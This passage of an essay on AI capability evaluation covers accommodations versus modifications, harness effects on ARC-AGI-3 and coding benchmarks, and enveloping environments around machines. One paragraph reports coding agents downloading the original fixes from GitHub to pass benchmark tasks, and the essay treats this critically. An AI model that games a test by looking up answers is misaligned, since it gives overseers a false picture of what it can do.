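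The rule depends on knowing what the construct includes, and people disagree about that. To check it against evidence, researchers use the *interaction hypothesis*, which Stephen Sireci, Stanley Scarpati and Shuhong Li reviewed in 2005. If a form of help only removes a barrier, it should raise the scores of students who face the barrier and leave other students' scores unchanged. Let $\Delta_D$ be the average gain of students with the relevant disability and $\Delta_N$ the average gain of students without it. The hypothesis is then

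$$\Delta_D > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta_N = 0$$

Large print, for instance, might raise the average score of students with poor eyesight from 50 to 65 while other students still average 70. If it raised both averages by 15 points, one would suspect that it had made the test itself easier.

The evidence that Sireci and his colleagues reviewed fits this pattern only loosely. The results were clearest for extra time, which helped students with disabilities but often helped other students too, though typically less. The reviewers concluded that the hypothesis needed qualifying. A weaker version, which other researchers call *differential boost*, requires only that students with disabilities gain more than other students. Reading the questions aloud in mathematics tests helped some students with disabilities, but the results were less consistent, partly because the studies differed so much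 in which students were tested and how the help was given.

Gains for everybody don't prove that extra time is a modification. If a mathematics test isn't supposed to measure speed, a tight time limit may be an irrelevant barrier for the whole class, and the sensible remedy is to relax it for everyone. The weaker version can also mislead in the other direction. A calculator in an arithmetic test will usually help students who are weak at arithmetic more than strong students, who were already near full marks, so it will produce a differential boost even though it does the work the test was meant to measure. Comparing gains can't establish what a test is meant to measure, though it is useful evidence once somebody has specified that.

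Testers could run the same comparison on models. Suppose two models have to find the cheapest flight on a travel site, and one reads screenshots well while the other reads them badly. If receiving the page as text helps the weaker reader a great deal and the stronger one hardly at all, the screenshot was probably a barrier. If a path-finding tool brings every model to a perfect score on mazes, the tool is probably solving the mazes. But all the models would also improve if testers lifted a limit on output length that had been cutting them off mid-answer, much as students generally improve with extra time.

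### Fair comparisons with people

Schools can treat one set of conditions as standard because most students manage with it, but no set of conditions is standard in that way for both people and machines. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that a difference in performance shows a difference in underlying competence only if the human and the machine were under comparable constraints, and that many published comparisons don't meet this condition.

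Firestone's main example is image classifiers. A classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't indicate that a pattern merely looks *like* a school bus. It may label a pattern of yellow and black stripes "school bus", and people take this as proof that it sees nothing the way they do. But when Zhenglong Zhou and Firestone asked people to label similar images using the machines' labels, people often chose the same label as the machine.

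Firestone recommended three remedies. Researchers can put human limits on machines, for example by blurring images to match human eyesight. They can put machines' limits on people, as in the experiment with labels. Or they can give each a version of the task suited to it, as psychologists do when they compare animal species. Millière and Rathkopf follow the same reasoning when they advise removing auxiliary demands from tests of language models.

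For agents, the third remedy often justifies changing the interface. An accountant works with a spreadsheet on a screen designed for human eyes and hands, so giving an agent the same figures as text may be the fairer comparison, although the two then see different things. However, if the accountant and the agent both have software that calculates the tax due, the comparison is fair but reveals little about whether either could work out the tax without it.

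### Sorting the support

Once a tester has named the capability being tested, they can classify each of the agent's supports as an accommodation or a modification.

| Support | Capability claimed | What the support does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | Repairing programs | Runs the commands that the model writes | Accommodation |
| Web page as text instead of a screenshot | Comparing prices in online shops | Spares the model from reading small print in an image | Accommodation |
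| Engineer's note that names the faulty line | Finding and repairing faults | Finds the fault | Modification |
| Program that tries answers until the hidden grader accepts one | Solving mathematics problems | Decides which answer is right | Modification |
| Search program that finds the relevant passage in a patient's history | Choosing a dose from the evidence | Brings the evidence to the model | Accommodation |
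| The same search program | Finding the evidence in a long history | Finds the evidence | Modification |

The search program is classified differently in the two rows, although it does the same thing in both. The same can happen with the reading test. Reading the passages aloud to a student with dyslexia removes a barrier if "reading" means understanding a text, but does part of the task if it includes decoding print. A developer can exploit this by seeing which supports the agent needed before choosing what to call the capability. Test designers guard against it by writing down what the test should measure before anybody takes it.

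A success still has value when the environment was modified. The agent still has to make the repair after reading the engineer's note, so its success is evidence that it can repair a fault once somebody has located it. A hospital whose nurses already mark the relevant passages can rely on an agent that chooses doses well from the evidence. But a hospital that wants to hand over the whole history needs to know how well the agent performs with the search program it will actually have, and how often that program misses the relevant passage.

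## What experiments on harnesses show

A hospital can find out what its search program contributes by running the same model with and without the program. In 2026 many researchers ran experiments like this, changing the harness but not the model. Some found that a new harness took a model from complete failure to near-perfect play, while others found that the change affected results no more than repeating the test did.

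### Games without instructions

Some of the largest effects come from ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation's benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Each game takes place on a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. The foundation accepted a game only if at least two out of ten members of the public could finish it the first time they saw it.

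The benchmark rewards efficiency as well as success. If a system clears a level in $a$ actions and the human baseline is $h$ actions, its score for that level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Levels the system doesn't clear score zero, and later levels count more. A system that finishes a whole game but takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, so a low score doesn't always mean the system got stuck.

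In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the unpublished games the foundation uses for official tests. The foundation had hired researchers to develop harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the full public set. A team at Duke University built one that lets the model run Python code to search the record of its moves. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0 to 97.1 percent in a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0 percent in another game, BP35.

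*ARC-AGI-3* draws two conclusions. The first is that models' failures weren't caused by an inability to read the grid or give a move in the required format. The result on TR87 supports this, since Opus 4.6 had to do both to score 97.1 percent. The second is that specially engineered harnesses are a poor measure of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), because success on games their builders have seen doesn't carry over to new ones. TR87 and BP35 are weaker evidence for this. Neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with, yet the harness's success carried over to TR87, though not to BP35.

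In line with Chollet's argument about developers' preparation, the foundation keeps harnesses off its official leaderboard. Every model gets the same short prompt and no tools, on the principle that future AGI systems "will not need task-specific external handholding". Anybody can submit results obtained with a harness to a separate community leaderboard, but the foundation doesn't check these results by default.

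No model can play these games without a harness, because some program has to send it each grid, pass on its move and control how much of the history to include. The foundation's own program did all of this, and the way it handled the history soon led to a dispute.

### A dispute about memory

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 7.8 percent in the official test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) blamed two features of the foundation's program. After every move, the program discarded the model's private reasoning, the text the model produces before its visible reply. The model still received its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The program also dropped the oldest part of the history when it grew beyond 175,000 characters.

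OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation. The other, *compaction*, summarizes a long history instead of cutting off its beginning. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI did not report the effect of each setting separately.

The official 7.8 percent doesn't belong in this comparison because it comes from the unpublished games. It is also unclear which set is harder. The foundation's paper called the public games materially easier, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now calls them harder than the unpublished set used for testing models.

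OpenAI's settings contain no information about the games, unlike a list of recorded moves. Chollet accepted this distinction in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings available to every customer. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers report the settings and the cost.

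The distinction between accommodations and modifications supports Chollet's answer. Human players remember why they made their last move, so if the test is about learning an unfamiliar game, letting the model keep its reasoning removes a barrier they didn't face. The Duke harness is a harder case because the human testers couldn't run code.

In September the foundation began reporting results from two harnesses. The *Standard* harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model can carry forward what it writes in its visible notes. The *Provider Adapter* harness also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and summarizes long histories, using features that the model's developer designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the unpublished games at six settings of reasoning effort, which control how much the model reasons before it replies.

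| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The foundation's summary compares the best score under the Standard harness, 62.7 percent, with the best under the Provider Adapter, 99.9 percent, but the two come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the gap ranges from 35.9 to 80.5 points. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting, at about $17,000 to $23,000 compared with $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness. Effort level greatly affects scores in the Standard harness but hardly changes them in the Provider Adapter. This may be because a model without its earlier reasoning has to work the game out again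 before each move, so it gains more from thinking longer.

According to the foundation, the two harnesses answer different questions. The Standard harness shows how models compare under the same minimal, provider-neutral interface. The Provider Adapter shows how well a model performs with the memory features its developer built for it. The foundation now publishes both results with labels. (In a third harness, where it could run code, Astra also wrote its own tools for each game.)

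The two results are useful for different purposes, and neither is the model's "real" score. The Provider Adapter column is more useful to a buyer who wants to know whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game, since it is closer to how people will use the model. A researcher comparing how well models from different companies choose what to write down needs the Standard column. The foundation adds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. That is a stricter requirement than people had to meet, because a human player who forgot their reasoning after every move would probably do badly too.

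### Facts that cannot be looked up again

Losing part of the history doesn't always hurt an agent. *When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026), an October study by a Microsoft researcher, examines when the loss makes an agent fail and when it only makes it work harder.

Lencevicius wrote a program that generates short artificial tasks. The model is given a fact early in each task, works through a series of routine steps, and then has to choose the option that matches the fact from a list of ten, so guessing succeeds about 10 percent of the time. The tasks come in two versions, and in only one of them can the model look the fact up again, by taking an extra step. There are also two harnesses. One keeps the full history, while the other keeps only the most recent 24,000 tokens, which no longer include the fact when the model needs it. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, attempted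 the same 200 tasks with every combination of version and harness.

| | Fact can be looked up again | Fact cannot be looked up again |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Truncated history | 200 of 200 | 15 of 200 |

Truncation therefore cut success from 100 to 7.5 percent in one version and cost nothing in the other. Lencevicius's main measure is the difference between the two penalties:

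$$(100 - 7.5) - (100 - 100) = 92.5 \text{ points}$$

The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 89.5 to 95.5 points. The 7.5 percent is unsurprising because a model that has permanently lost a fact can only guess, and Lencevicius says that this part was true by construction. The contrast with the version that offered a lookup is more informative. The model used the lookup 201 times in 200 tasks, and a tester who tried only that version would have concluded that truncation is harmless.

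Truncation also cost 2.9 to 4.0 times as much money, even though the shorter history contained fewer tokens. Providers charge much less for text that repeats the beginning of an earlier request, and dropping old turns changes that beginning.

Adding a sentence to the prompt inviting the model to carry context forward in its replies raised its rate of success without a lookup from 7.5 to 28.5 percent. The model's notes contained the fact in only 21.5 percent of the tasks, but it used the fact correctly whenever they did, so its failures came from not writing the fact down.

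Lencevicius repeated the main comparison with Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic. Given the truncated history, the model completed all 200 tasks with a lookup and none of the 200 without one. Without the lookup, it scored below GPT-6 Luna because it gave no answer instead of guessing. Harding and Sharadin's protocol would not count those replies as attempts, so a tester following it would discard the runs that show what the harness had removed.

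### Taking the gap apart

Lencevicius also tried to find out which features of the Provider Adapter raise scores on ARC-AGI-3. He ran Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four harnesses, changing roughly one component at a time. The Standard harness drops old turns, while the second harness in the table replaces them with a summary. The third also removes the invitation to take notes, which the Provider Adapter also lacks. The last is the Provider Adapter, which sends the model's earlier reasoning back to it.

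| Harness | FT09 | SB26 | R11L | CD82 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.11 | 5.44 | 6.45 | 6.94 | 9.24 |
| Summaries and notes | 100.00 | 100.00 | 11.21 | 41.11 | 63.08 |
| Summaries only | 18.06 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 12.95 | 36.32 |
| Provider Adapter | 100.00 | 100.00 | 14.29 | 73.02 | 71.83 |

The whole gap is 62.59 points. Summaries recovered 53.84 points, or 86 percent of the gap, without any of the model's earlier reasoning. Removing the invitation to take notes then lost 43 percent of the gap, and sending back the reasoning recovered 57 percent, which closed it. These shares might have been different if Lencevicius had made the changes in another order.

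These shares are very uncertain. They come from one model and four games, with one counted run for each game and harness, and Lencevicius chose games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help. Two runs of FT09 in the Standard harness scored 58.17 and 18.11. A summaries-only run of FT09 scored 71.43 but was replaced, and counting it instead of the 18.06 in the table would reduce the share for reasoning from 57 to 35 percent. The results do suggest that OpenAI's two settings can each affect scores, and that a summary with notes may provide much of the benefit of retained reasoning, though nothing helped much on R11L.

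### Small differences in success on coding tasks

When a coding agent loses its notes about a programmer's files, the files are still there. If Lencevicius's contrast applies to real work, which he doesn't claim, memory should matter less in coding than in games whose rules the agent has to infer.

Most of the coding studies use *SWE-bench* or a benchmark derived from it. The agent receives a real software project and a description of a fault or missing feature, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. SWE-agent (2024) made the harness itself a subject of research by giving models an interface designed for them. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) reports that SWE-agent resolved 12.5 percent of the tasks and credits it with showing that the interface can matter as much as the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design,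 reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet later resolved 52.8 percent of one set of tasks in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line, and 63.2 percent in SWE-agent, which has more tools.

Several studies from 2026 found smaller differences. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. For each model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, and most of these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. Tokens used per solved task differed about fortyfold.

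Part of that fortyfold gap may come from differences in how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev name as one likely cause. The figures for Goose, which had the lowest token count, work out to about 750 tokens per turn with one of the models. That is very little for an agent that has to resend its history on every call.

In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, running each model in its maker's harness and in a neutral one. He withdrew the cost results in an earlier version of the study after finding that his software had counted some stored text twice. His corrected estimates are much smaller. The neutral harness cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much per solved task with Opus and 1.2 times as much with GPT-5.5, though missing usage records make it uncertain which harness was cheaper for Opus. Success rates in the two harnesses differed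 by 1.25 percentage points for each model, in opposite directions, and chance could explain both differences.

For Opus 4.8, however, the average conceals two much larger differences. The maker's harness did 9.0 points worse on 61 tasks from software projects and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest problems, which almost cancel out:

$$\frac{61}{80}(-9.0) + \frac{19}{80}(+23.7) \approx -1.25$$

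Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the data, so a new study needs to confirm it. If one does, a company that only maintains software should ignore the average and use the neutral harness.

The scoring rule also affected the comparison. With Opus, the neutral harness hit a 20-minute limit in 32 of its 160 runs, and the maker's harness in only one. Arjmandi graded whatever code existed when time ran out, and 11 of the 32 passed. He had written in one of his planning documents that every timeout should count as a failure. Under that rule, the neutral harness would have fallen from 80 successes to 69, well below the 78 for the maker's harness. The two harnesses produce correct code about equally often, but the neutral one is more likely to need over 20 minutes.

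### Comparing a new harness with a second run

Agents often get different results on repeated runs of the same test. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han of Shandong University used this variation as the baseline for comparing harnesses. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and repeated runs of every model in an unchanged harness to measure this variation.

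On the 45 hardest tasks, repeating a run changed the outcome of a median of 13 percent of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13 percent, while switching models changed 26 percent. No harness seemed to reliably solve particular tasks that the others didn't. Two Qwen models had enough repeated runs to check this, and the tasks that only one harness solved in the first run were mostly not the ones it alone solved in the second.

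Liu and Han also ran four models on a larger set of 447 tasks. Eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were small enough to rule out a true gap of more than 5 points. With Qwen3.8-27B, however, OpenCode did 8 to 9 points worse than the other harnesses. Liu and Han traced this mainly to a limit on the length of a single reply. When a reply hit the limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, and 33 of the 34 runs that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest tasks in two runs, but the two harnesses differed by less than 2 points on the larger set.

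Cost varied more. The most expensive harness cost less than 10 percent more than the cheapest with some models, but 3 to 4 times as much with another. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Mini-SWE-agent can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps.

Other studies found much the same. *A coding agent’s harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes HarnessTax, a study from the University of California, Berkeley, and the evaluation company Arena. The choice of harness changed success rates by a few points but multiplied the cost. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the choice among three harnesses made almost no difference to the success rates of two models but changed that of a third, Inkling, by 5.8 to 7.5 points. The harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in success,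 the model 2.7 percent and the task 32 percent. These percentages depend on which harnesses a study includes, and the choice among three good ones will explain little of the variation.

### Where the differences are large

In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) found much larger gaps with seven general-purpose harnesses, many of them made for everyday assistants rather than for programmers. They ran three models on 350 tasks and repeated every combination three times, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the gaps. Qwen 3.6-flash solved 38.5 percent of the tasks in its worst harness and 62.8 percent in its best, a gap of 24.3 points. The other two models had gaps of about 10 points.

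Changing how one harness connected to the benchmark made an even larger difference. At first Zheng and colleagues required the model to write out its changes as a patch, a text format with exact line numbers and context. The model solved 19.3 percent of the tasks, and the grading software could not apply 69.1 percent of the patches. They then let the model edit the files directly and had their own software produce the patch. With the same model and harness, success rose to 71.2 percent. If the capability is repairing software, this change is clearly an accommodation, because programmers don't write patches by hand either.

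Deng and colleagues had found a similar problem with Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. It scored poorly on SWE-Bench Pro because it had difficulty editing several files, and the average solution in that benchmark changes about four. They gave no figures for Agentless and used SWE-agent for their main results. A tester who had used only Agentless might have blamed the models for the low scores.

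In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran three small models in six harnesses on 100 tasks. Companies can host all three models on their own computers.

| Model | OpenCode | OpenHands | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent | AutoCodeRover | Agentless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 61 | 63 | 57 | 22 | 19 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 51 | 42 | 49 | 51 | 28 | 23 |
| Devstral-Small | 44 | 54 | 22 | 31 | 27 | 17 |

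The gap between the best and worst harness is 44 points for Qwen3-Coder-Next, 28 for GLM-4.7-Flash and 37 for Devstral-Small. Some of this comes from the set-up, since the researchers ran AutoCodeRover and Agentless without some of their usual testing steps. Without those two harnesses, the gaps shrink to 41, 9 and 32 points. SWE-agent ties for the best harness when it runs GLM-4.7-Flash but is the worst of the remaining four when it runs Qwen3-Coder-Next. Devstral-Small did best in OpenHands, whose team helped develop it.

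Zhao and colleagues also point out that Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 79 of the tasks in at least one harness but only 63 in its best single harness. This is weaker evidence that harnesses bring out different abilities, because six attempts give a model more chances to solve a task than one, even in an unchanged harness. The study didn't include repeated runs.

Large gaps also appear outside coding. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a set of 77 digital tasks such as looking things up and making plans, GPT-5.6 Luna passed 32 percent of them in OpenAI's Codex and between 13 and 22 percent in three other harnesses. According to *Mingbird* (2026), Jason Starace found that the same model's scores differed by up to 28 points on GAIA, a test for general assistants.

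In some cases the agent's surroundings contained the answer. Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, and in 71 percent of the runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the original programmers' fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded these runs and blocked the network. Zheng and colleagues found later versions of the code, including the fixes, in the history of many projects. Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points after they removed these versions. Finding an existing fix may be sensible at work, but it's poor evidence that an agent could repair a fault nobody has repaired before.

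### Whether stronger models need less support

Strong models may need less help, which would reconcile these studies, and there is some evidence for this. One study compared the parts of a single harness across four models, and *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) quotes its conclusion that planning support is "an accuracy scaffold for weaker models" and "a cost saver for stronger models". Success rates on Liu and Han's larger set of tasks differed by only about 2 points between harnesses with Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model they ran in all three.

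The blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) tested this idea on 13 models that the software company Ramp had run both in their own harnesses and in a generic one. Opus 5.5 scored 3.4 points higher in the generic harness, while GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model, scored 9.8 points lower. Across all 13 models, however, a general measure of intelligence accounted for only about 30 percent of the variation in these changes, and the trend narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8, although their intelligence scores were almost equal.

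Small gaps for strong models can also be a ceiling effect. If a model already solves 95 percent of the tasks, no harness can add more than 5 points. Zheng and colleagues' results look different if one calculates how many of a model's failures disappeared when it moved from its worst harness to its best:

| Model | Worst harness | Best harness | Gap in points | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
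| Qwen 3.6-flash | 38.5% | 62.8% | 24.3 | 40% |
| GLM 5.1 | 62.9% | 73.1% | 10.2 | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 71.5% | 81.7% | 10.2 | 36% |

In points, the weakest model benefited by far the most. As a share of failures, the strongest benefited almost as much.

Other results don't fit the idea. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the model with the highest score had the largest gap. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compared five harnesses on very small models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The gap between the best and worst harness ranged from 60 to 79 points, with no clear trend as the models got larger. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, gained 36 points from the Provider Adapter at maximum effort.

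A better explanation considers what the harness supplies. A strong model can make its own plan and use a plain command line for tasks that a weaker model needs special tools to do, so those supports matter less as models improve. But no model can use text that the harness has deleted and that it can't look up again, or finish a reply after the harness has ended the run. These limits seem to explain Astra's gap in the games and Qwen3.8-27B's losses in OpenCode.

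If the explanation is right, strong coding models would also do worse when the harness left them too little room to work. Sydney Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, tested part of this by limiting the context window to 20,480 tokens, far less than agents usually have. The first version of the harness supplied the full conversation in order. The second shortened old tool results as the window filled up and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second, which also helped three other models without any adjustment. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the strongest models.

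A harness can also take over part of a model's reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), an AI system built harnesses for GPT-5.4-mini without seeing the final test questions. The best harness raised the small model's average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49 to about 76 percent, and on each benchmark the model outscored the larger GPT-5.4 running without a harness. The gains were greatest where the builder could turn the reasoning into fixed rules. On BigToM, which asks what characters in a story believe, accuracy with the harness reached almost 100 percent because the questions follow a pattern that software can exploit.

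## Restricted domains and capability tiers

Engineers can make parts of the real world as uniform as the BigToM questions, and a machine that can handle only uniform situations will do well there.

### Building the world around the machine

Floridi calls reshaping an environment to suit a machine *enveloping*. The word comes from robotics, where a robot's envelope is the space in which it can reach and work. A car factory delivers each door to a welding robot at the same height and angle, so the robot can weld it without being able to recognize a door. The box around a dishwasher is also an envelope. Floridi thinks people have been enveloping much larger spaces for decades, including warehouses and city streets, mostly without noticing.

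He explains why this works by distinguishing complex tasks from difficult ones. A task is *complex* if it takes a lot of computation or other resources, and *difficult* if it takes a lot of skill. Tying a shoelace takes only a few steps but is difficult. Computers handle complexity well but difficulty badly, so engineers look for ways to turn difficult tasks into complex ones. For example, washing a plate by hand takes some skill with slippery objects. A dishwasher replaces that skill with hot water, pressure and an hour of running time.

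Enveloping can also change how people behave. In *The Fourth Revolution* (2014), Floridi compared people and their machines to a married couple in which one partner does more and more of the housework but is stubborn, while the other is flexible and increasingly lazy. The household ends up arranged around the stubborn partner. Someone who rinses the plates, turns all the bowls the same way and stops buying wooden spoons raises the dishwasher's success rate.

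### Toy worlds

AI researchers could get a suitable world more easily by inventing one. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote SHRDLU, a program that discussed a simulated table of colored blocks and moved the blocks on request. A user could tell it that he owned the blocks that weren't red, ask whether he owned anything in the box, and get the right answer. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who led AI research at MIT, called such settings *micro-worlds*. They hoped researchers could master many micro-worlds and gradually join them into something like ordinary understanding.

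In the 1979 edition of *What Computers Can't Do*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that micro-worlds could not be extended to the real world because they aren't small pieces of it. He held that people who know their way around a shop or a courtroom rely on a general understanding of human life, without which these places would make no sense. SHRDLU stored a list of blocks with an owner's name attached, which was enough for its simulated table. But ownership in the real world also involves gifts, debts, theft and inheritance, and a longer list of blocks would not help a program understand them. Dreyfus later illustrated the mistake with his brother Stuart's joke that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

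Dreyfus was right about the method. Nobody built a generally competent program by joining micro-worlds together, and Winograd himself gave up the approach. The systems that now discuss both blocks and inheritance learned from an enormous range of text, without a programmer to describe each domain. But they are also evidence against Dreyfus's stronger suspicion that a program could not acquire the common-sense background at all without a body and a human upbringing, because they had no upbringing and can still handle ownership well enough to draft a will.

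His criticism still applies when people make a wider claim from one success. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also toy worlds. They are better evidence than SHRDLU's blocks because the player has to discover the rules, whereas Winograd wrote the rules of the blocks world into the program. But a high score in them doesn't establish that a system can run a shop.

Dreyfus pointed out that success in a simple world doesn't carry over to the ordinary one. The engineers Floridi describes avoid this problem by making the ordinary world simpler.

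### Brackets in a car factory

Car factories are among the places most thoroughly reshaped to suit robots, and in 2026 humanoid robots began to do useful work in them. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a Google DeepMind model that turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. Google had tried it on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line would need them, succeeding 96 percent of the time. One model kept track of the whole procedure while another controlled the arms and hands.

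Picking brackets from a bulk bin required more of the robots than traditional factory automation does. The brackets lie at all angles and partly cover one another, so the robot has to find one it can grasp. An older robot would have needed someone to lay them out in fixed positions first. The humanoid shape also lets a robot stand where a person stood, so the factory needs less rebuilding.

Every part was a metal bracket, and the production schedule had already determined which ones the line needed. The robots didn't have to fit the brackets to a car or do any other task a worker might do during a shift.

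Google did not disclose how long the robots worked, how many attempts they made or how fast the line was moving. A rate of 96 percent could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts or from 4,800 in 5,000, and the second would be far stronger evidence. It also matters what counted as one success. If the figure refers to single brackets, and a container takes ten of them with an independent chance of error each time, the share of containers without a mistake is

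$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66$$

A third of the containers would then need correcting.

*Humanoid Robotics Leap to 98 Percent Success Rate in Assembly* (Christa) describes a humanoid robot at one assembly station in Xiaomi's car plant. In March the company reported a success rate of 90.2 percent over three hours, at 76 seconds per cycle, or about 14 failures in 142 cycles. Within a few months the rate had risen to 98 percent, one point below Xiaomi's figure for humans. At that rate, the robot would fail about three times in the same three hours. A factory manager can work out from these numbers whether one person could look after several robots.

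The Google model's success rate on other tasks varied widely. In the company's own tests, reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), the model closed the lid of a toolbox in 93 percent of attempts, took a hanging cup down and put it on a table in 75 percent, and swept debris into a dustpan with a brush in 52 percent. The earlier model had never succeeded at the toolbox or dustpan task, so the progress is real, but a buyer who heard only "96 percent" would expect the new model to sweep much more reliably than it does.

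### Software written for agents

Programmers are now enveloping software, or reshaping it to suit AI agents. To file an expense claim, a person has to find the right page, guess what "cost center" means and notice that the button stays gray until the date is in the right format. Agents often get stuck on such steps. In the position paper *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) argue that programmers should redesign software for agents instead of adapting agents to software made for people.

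They define an *agent interface* as a software layer made for machines to call, with structured inputs, explicit meanings and predictable results. An expense system might offer a single function, `submit_claim(amount, date, category)`. The function would list the permitted categories, reject a badly formatted date with a clear message, and let the agent safely retry after a lost connection. The pages for human users could remain, mainly so people can supervise the agents and handle exceptions.

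Wang and colleagues report no experiments, so the size of the benefit is an open question. They also don't settle how large each function should be, noting that large functions are inflexible and small ones leave the agent more planning to do. The choice affects capability claims too. An agent that calls `submit_claim` still has to read the receipt and choose the category, whereas one that calls `process_receipt(image)` only has to forward a photograph, much as a model can forward a maze to a path-finder.

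An agent interface works for any agent that can send a properly formed request, whereas a dishwasher's box serves only one machine. If most companies adopt such interfaces, they will stop looking like special help. People say a car can drive without mentioning that it depends on paved roads. Similarly, "can file expenses" could become an ordinary, correct description of an agent because the offices around it had changed.

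### An average over every environment

One could try to include all environments instead of deciding which are normal. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed ten definitions of human intelligence by psychologists into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed this as a formula.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased toward heads, an agent that keeps count will eventually notice and switch to guessing two.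 The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent, represented as the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and earlier actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, represented as the probability of each observation and reward after any such history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
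- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of all these weighted results, is the agent's *universal intelligence*.

Each environment $\mu$ has weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Every extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description. The weights have to be unequal because $E$ is infinite and equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter chose to favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. An agent that reasons this way should be rewarded on average.

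Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. It gets a low weight, even though an agent that does nothing succeeds in it.

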